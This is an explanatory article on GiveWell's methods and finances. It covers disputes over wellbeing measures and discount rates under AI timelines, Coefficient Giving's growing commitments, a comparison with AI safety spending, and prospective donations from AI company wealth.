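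The other critique came from the Happier Lives Institute, a research group that wants charities judged by how much they improve people's own ratings of their lives. It recommended StrongMinds, which offers group therapy for depression in Uganda. Hassenfeld agreed that wellbeing was important and hoped GiveWell would include it more explicitly, but he thought most of the disagreement was about evidence. People who have received therapy may overstate their improvement to please surveyors, so GiveWell multiplied the measured effect by 0.8. It then multiplied by 0.75 because the program might work less well at scale, bringing the total reduction to 40%. Hassenfeld said the institute made neither adjustment, and admitted he had little idea what the right numbers were.

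Philosophy mattered more when the two groups compared saving lives with improving them, because the value of saving a life depends on the neutral point, the rating at which life is barely worth living. If someone rates their life at 4 out of 10 and the neutral point is 3, saving them is worth one point for each year they live. If the neutral point is 0.5, which Hassenfeld recalled GiveWell using, saving them is worth 3.5 points a year. Hassenfeld disliked the higher neutral point because it implied that many poor people would choose death, and he wanted to hear from those people first. GiveWell's figures therefore depend on contested moral judgments too, though longtermists must make them about far more people.

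### Could rapid AI progress change the value of health programs?

AI could also affect GiveWell's estimates directly. If AI transforms the world within ten years, a program whose benefits arrive in twenty may do much less or much more good than expected.

GiveWell does not appear to have published an analysis of this question. It has written about AI mostly as a research tool for criticizing reports and catching errors in spreadsheets. The closest thing in its models is the discount rate, the percentage by which it reduces the value of extra income for each year of delay. A rough internal document from GiveWell (2020) recommended 4%. Of this, 1.4 percentage points cover events that might prevent the benefits, including catastrophe and major economic change, but the document does not mention AI.

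A 1.4% annual chance amounts to roughly a one-in-four chance of such an event over 20 years. That could be consistent with Karnofsky's 2016 forecast, but many people now expect transformative AI much sooner. In *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, Conrad (2026) put the chance at 50% or more within six years, equivalent to about 11% a year. Conrad, who makes grants for alternatives to meat, argued that funders outside AI were mostly failing to plan for this.

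A higher discount rate would least affect programs that save lives soon. GiveWell does not discount deaths averted, and a bed net given out this year provides most of its protection within a few years. GiveWell told a reader that raising the discount rate to 10% would probably not change its list of top charities. Deworming would be affected more, because its expected benefits come when treated children grow up. Income that arrives in 20 years keeps 46% of its value at a 4% discount rate but only 15% at 10%. Sanjay Joshi of the charity research group SoGive tentatively suggested a much smaller increase, to 4.8%, mainly to allow for catastrophic risks, which would make deworming about 15% less cost-effective.

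The value of saving a life could also change, but people who expect powerful AI disagree about the direction. Cleo Nardo, assuming that AI would go well, argued on the EA Forum that such people should favor charities that save lives over those that raise incomes, because a child saved today might have a much longer and richer life. Another user, aaboyles, worried that AI would go badly and thought cash looked better because it helps people at once, whereas a catastrophe may come soon enough to prevent most of the years that a bed net would add to a child's life.

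Researchers are equally unsure what AI will do to poor countries. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) found that AI could speed up the search for vaccines and treatments, but might also strengthen repressive governments and remove the factory jobs that have traditionally made poor countries richer. It still described ordinary health and development programs as "an important lever" for improving lives.

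Coefficient Giving, GiveWell's largest funder, has started to look into the question. In *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, it admitted that the "vast majority" of its work on health and growth was not focused on the possibility of transformative AI, and it offered $10 million to $30 million in grants to help fill the gap. One suggested project is research on how cost-effectiveness estimates should change, for example by giving health a different weight relative to income.

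## How much money has GiveWell directed, and where does it come from?

GiveWell directed $427 million to health and poverty programs in 2025 and raised $616 million, more than in any earlier year. It expects those programs to save about 86,000 lives. Most of the money came from a few dozen very rich donors. The largest single funder, Coefficient Giving, committed just over $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations in the decade to 2025, and has since promised $4.5 billion for 2026 through 2028.

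### How GiveWell counts its money

For years up to 2020, GiveWell reported "money moved", the total that donors gave to charities because of its research. It has since replaced this with two figures, according to its *Metrics Report 2025* (2026). "Funds raised" is everything donors gave or committed during the year, including gifts sent directly to charities on GiveWell's recommendation. "Funds directed" is the money GiveWell recommended for particular programs that year, plus gifts that its research prompted donors to make to its top charities.

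The amounts GiveWell raises and directs in a year can differ widely. If a donor gives $1 million in December 2025 and GiveWell grants it to a malaria program the following June, the money counts as raised in 2025 and directed in 2026. The older measure, "money moved," usually counted such a gift once, in the year the donor gave it, so the older totals are not directly comparable with the newer ones. GiveWell also counts the full value of a multi-year grant when it commits the money, though the charity may receive less if it doesn't meet the grant's conditions.

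GiveWell's metrics year runs from 1 February to 31 January because many people donate in late December and early January. The $427 million directed in 2025 is more than the $418 million GiveWell reported in grants because it also includes gifts that donors earmarked for a particular top charity.

### Who gave the money

GiveWell raised nearly $600 million in 2021 but $355 million in 2023. The last column of the table below combines money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) with gifts that other donors sent directly to charities. Open Philanthropy accounted for $100 million of that column's total in each year from 2023 to 2025.

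| Metrics year | Total raised | Other donors, through GiveWell | Open Philanthropy, and gifts sent straight to charities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | nearly $600 million | $216 million | about $380 million |
| 2023 | $355 million | $214 million | $141 million |
| 2024 | $415 million | $256 million | $159 million |
| 2025 | $616 million | $496 million | $120 million |

Other donors' gifts through GiveWell barely changed between 2021 and 2023, so nearly all of the fall was in the last column. In 2025 those gifts almost doubled. The total grew 49% that year, though GiveWell thinks the true figure was nearer 54% because it stopped tracking some direct gifts that were hard to verify.

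A small group of donors drove the increase. In 2025, GiveWell received $360 million from 39 donors who each gave $1 million or more, up from $151 million from 26 such donors in 2024. The 39 supplied nearly three-quarters of what other donors gave through GiveWell. About two-thirds of GiveWell's donors gave less than $1,000 each, for a total of about $6 million.

GiveWell has fewer donors than it did in 2021, although demand for its recommendations has grown greatly among people who can give millions. Excluding anonymous donors, it counted almost 42,000 in 2021, about 31,000 in 2024 and 35,000 in 2025.

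GiveWell's donors seem to trust its judgment. Returning donors gave 77% more in 2025 than in 2024, and about 95% of the money raised was not earmarked for a particular charity. GiveWell used that freedom to fund a wider range of work, and the top charities' share of funds directed fell from 76% to 29%. GiveWell attributed the drop to the charities' funding needs that year rather than to a loss of confidence in them.

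### Why Open Philanthropy gave less after 2022

In October 2023 Open Philanthropy said it would give $300 million to GiveWell's recommendations from 2023 to 2025. It had raised its "bar", the least good per dollar it would accept from a global health grant. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) gives three reasons: its assets had declined, it was shifting money within its portfolio, and it had found more cost-effective opportunities. The post does not say whether the portfolio shift favored AI risk.

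Coefficient Giving's bar rose to about 2,100, meaning each dollar had to do as much good as giving about $2,100 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. GiveWell uses a different unit, so Coefficient Giving needs an exchange rate to compare its grants with GiveWell's. A change in that rate later helped GiveWell get more money.

To set the rate, researchers from each organization estimated the value of a sample of the other's grants. In 2025, Coefficient Giving's estimates for GiveWell's grants averaged 1.11 times GiveWell's own. The two organizations disagreed much more about Coefficient Giving's grants, many of which funded policy and research efforts with a low chance of success. Coefficient Giving's estimates for its grants were about three times GiveWell's, compared with 1.27 times in a similar exercise in 2022. GiveWell was more skeptical about how often such grants succeed and how long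 their effects last.

Coefficient Giving decided to give both sets of researchers equal weight. This change, along with new data on how much of the benefit of GiveWell's grants comes from better health, raised its estimate of the value of GiveWell's recommendations by 44%. GiveWell had also raised only $307 million from other donors in 2024, against a median projection of $421 million, which left more good programs without money. In December 2025, Coefficient Giving committed $175 million for 2026.

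GiveWell's distrust of long shots thus directly affected a large funder's budget. But the comparison covered only Coefficient Giving's global health and wellbeing work, so it doesn't show how the value of malaria nets compares with that of AI safety work.

### From $175 million to $4.5 billion

By July 2026 GiveWell had committed over $400 million in grants that year, and it expected the full-year total to approach or exceed $1 billion. Its research team had grown from 38 to 79 people in about two years, and its malaria researchers expected to direct nearly three times as much money as in 2025.

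GiveWell had also lowered its threshold from 8 times its benchmark to 6, because it expected more money. A program that barely qualifies now does three-quarters as much good per dollar as one that barely qualified before. GiveWell estimated that the change might add about $90 million in grants in 2026. Most of the programs it funds score well above the threshold. One 2026 grant, $10 million for contraceptives and other reproductive health supplies, scored about 19 times the benchmark.

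On 23 July, Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations to $1 billion. It wrote in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) that it did so mainly because it expected much more money for global health in the coming years, both from Good Ventures and from others. If that money arrives, the best programs will soon have plenty of funders, so a dollar does more good now, while they are still short of money. Charities also need time to hire staff and expand before they can use much larger sums.

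A secondary reason was that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures generally expect that transformative AI, if handled safely, could make the world so much richer that global health would need less charity. That favors spending a fixed global health budget sooner. Belief in transformative AI therefore contributed to more funding for malaria nets in this case, although it draws some other donors away from them.

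Coefficient Giving also halved its bar for global health grants, from about 2,000 to about 1,000. By its own conversion, the new bar is 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark, below GiveWell's new threshold of 6 times. This suggested that GiveWell's least cost-effective grants were better than Coefficient Giving's, a reason to move money toward GiveWell.

In July Coefficient Giving called the increase "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state". But on 30 November it announced much larger commitments of $1.5 billion for GiveWell's core grantmaking in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria across 2027 and 2028 (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*). Reid wrote that it did so mainly because Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna wanted to give their money away faster.

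By the date of the announcement, Coefficient Giving had funded 30 of GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, worth $373.4 million. It had yet to grant most of the $1 billion it had committed for that year.

To spend more, GiveWell and Coefficient Giving are turning to very large grants and big international organizations. Together they gave the Against Malaria Foundation $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Coefficient Giving's largest grant to date. GiveWell has promised up to $214 million for the malaria vaccine program of Gavi, which helps vaccinate children in poor countries. GiveWell has also partnered with the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, the largest international funder of malaria programs. The Global Fund (2026) announced the partnership's first $55 million on the same day as Reid's post.

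### How the money compares with spending on AI risk

Coefficient Giving has increased its AI spending just as sharply. The AI figures below come from its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) and cover technical safety research, security and efforts to build the field.

| Year | Committed to GiveWell's recommendations | Committed to AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $100 million | $168 million |
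| 2025 | $100 million | $351 million |
| 2026 | $1 billion | over $1 billion (expected) |

AI safety received three and a half times as much as GiveWell's recommendations in 2025, but the two amounts are about equal for 2026. The 2026 comparison somewhat overstates GiveWell's funding, because its figure is money set aside, much of which had not reached charities by the end of November. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to its AI portfolio. But the table leaves out the global health grants that Coefficient Giving chooses itself. It also leaves out biosecurity, which received $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026.

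Some people in the movement objected to the larger sums for GiveWell. Dalva, an EA Forum user, called the decision a bad one for people with a wide range of views on AI and biosecurity, but was much less opposed after hearing that the money might not come at the expense of those causes.

The two budgets are a poor guide to which cause is better, because they partly reflect how easily each field can absorb money. Coefficient Giving said that a shortage of staff time was the main constraint on its AI and biosecurity work. It can pass $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations with little extra work, and programs that deliver nets or vaccines are easier to expand than research. The budgets also depend on the wealth of Coefficient Giving's funders. Good Ventures' available assets rose by roughly half between the end of 2023 and December 2025, which allowed more spending on every cause without any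 new evidence about nets or AI.

### Money made from AI

Much of the new philanthropic money that Coefficient Giving expects depends on what it called "some extremely volatile assets". It did not name them, but they are probably shares in AI companies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that an expected $40 billion a year in new giving depended on two companies' stock market listings.

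Anthropic has since gone public. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. In March 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the co-founders' pledges at about $37.8 billion in total, around 60 times what GiveWell raised in 2025.

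It is unclear how much of this GiveWell will receive. Many Anthropic employees have ties to effective altruism, and Transformer suggested that donors who rely on GiveWell or Coefficient Giving for advice could send large sums to causes unrelated to AI, such as bed nets. AI safety groups and political campaigns will compete for the same money. The pledges are also voluntary. David Callahan, editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that the very rich often give little at first, though he expected Anthropic's founders to follow through eventually.

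Anthropic itself plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund if its stockholders agree. The company's board could add another 2% each time Anthropic's value grows by half above a set baseline. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) lists large donations to traditional nonprofits and payments to particular groups of people as possible uses. One example it gives of the fund's purpose is helping workers displaced by AI. Global health charities might benefit, but the company has not promised them anything.

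OpenAI is also exploring ways to share its wealth, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026). Its nonprofit arm, the OpenAI Foundation, could become a major donor to global health, but any estimate of GiveWell's share would be a guess.

GiveWell is planning for this money, though it does not name the source. In July it said it expected "substantial new philanthropic resources" in the coming years and wanted its staff, its grantees and countries' health systems to be ready. AI wealth may already account for some of the growth in 2025, but GiveWell does not publish how its largest donors made their fortunes.

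One formal arrangement already links AI profits to malaria nets. Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in for-profit companies that work on AI safety or biosecurity. In October 2026 it announced that it would normally donate any resulting shares immediately to the Against Malaria Foundation, though it may choose other recipients in future. It did this to keep its work on AI policy independent, since a funder that owned part of an AI company could profit from the rules it supported. The Against Malaria Foundation warned donors in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) that the gift would produce no cash for some time and that its value was uncertain.

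### How much does GiveWell depend on one funder?

The 20% cap on any one donor's share of operating costs protects GiveWell's own budget well. Those costs were $23 million in 2025, so no donor could have paid more than about $4.6 million, and Coefficient Giving paid only about $40,000. GiveWell also received $199 million in 2025 that it could spend on anything, including its own work, so it could keep paying its researchers if Coefficient Giving stopped funding it.

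The cap does not cover grants, where GiveWell depends much more on Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving supplied 16% of the money GiveWell raised in 2025. If other donors gave as much in 2026 as they did in 2025, about $516 million, Coefficient Giving's $1 billion would make up about two-thirds of the total. Other donors increased their giving by 68% in 2025, but they would have to nearly double it to match that $1 billion.

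In 2023, GiveWell's total was far below its 2021 level because one funder had changed its plans, even though other donors' gifts held steady. A similar cut could happen after 2028, and it would be much larger and would affect charities that had hired staff and expanded because of the new money. Coefficient Giving acknowledged that shifts in the two organizations' funding bars could make it "a far more substantial or far less substantial funder" of GiveWell's recommendations.

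GiveWell holds a reserve to soften such shocks. It aims to start each year with enough money for all of that year's grants, and it began 2025 with $413 million available, nearly enough to cover the grants it approved that year. The reserve gives charities some warning before cuts reach them, but it has to grow as grantmaking does.

A dominant funder can also influence which programs receive money. Coefficient Giving has usually paid charities directly and can reject any grant GiveWell recommends. For the new $2 billion malaria commitment, however, it will give the money to GiveWell, which will make the grants itself. This arrangement gives GiveWell more control, although the two organizations still share board members.

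Some in the movement fear that one flawed method could misdirect a lot of money, or that the rush to spend will favor large charities over small experimental ones. So far, GiveWell has broadened its support, from 34 organizations in 2024 to 67 in 2025, but the largest commitments of 2026 went to well-established ones.

Gifts from newly rich AI employees would reduce GiveWell's reliance on Coefficient Giving but might not make its income safer. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspected that Moskovitz's wealth was heavily exposed to AI. Chen asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter relayed an AI model's estimate of 10% and said their own guess would be higher, if anything. In such a crash, Good Ventures' assets, the wealth of Anthropic's donors and the shares promised to the Against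 Malaria Foundation could all lose value at the same time.
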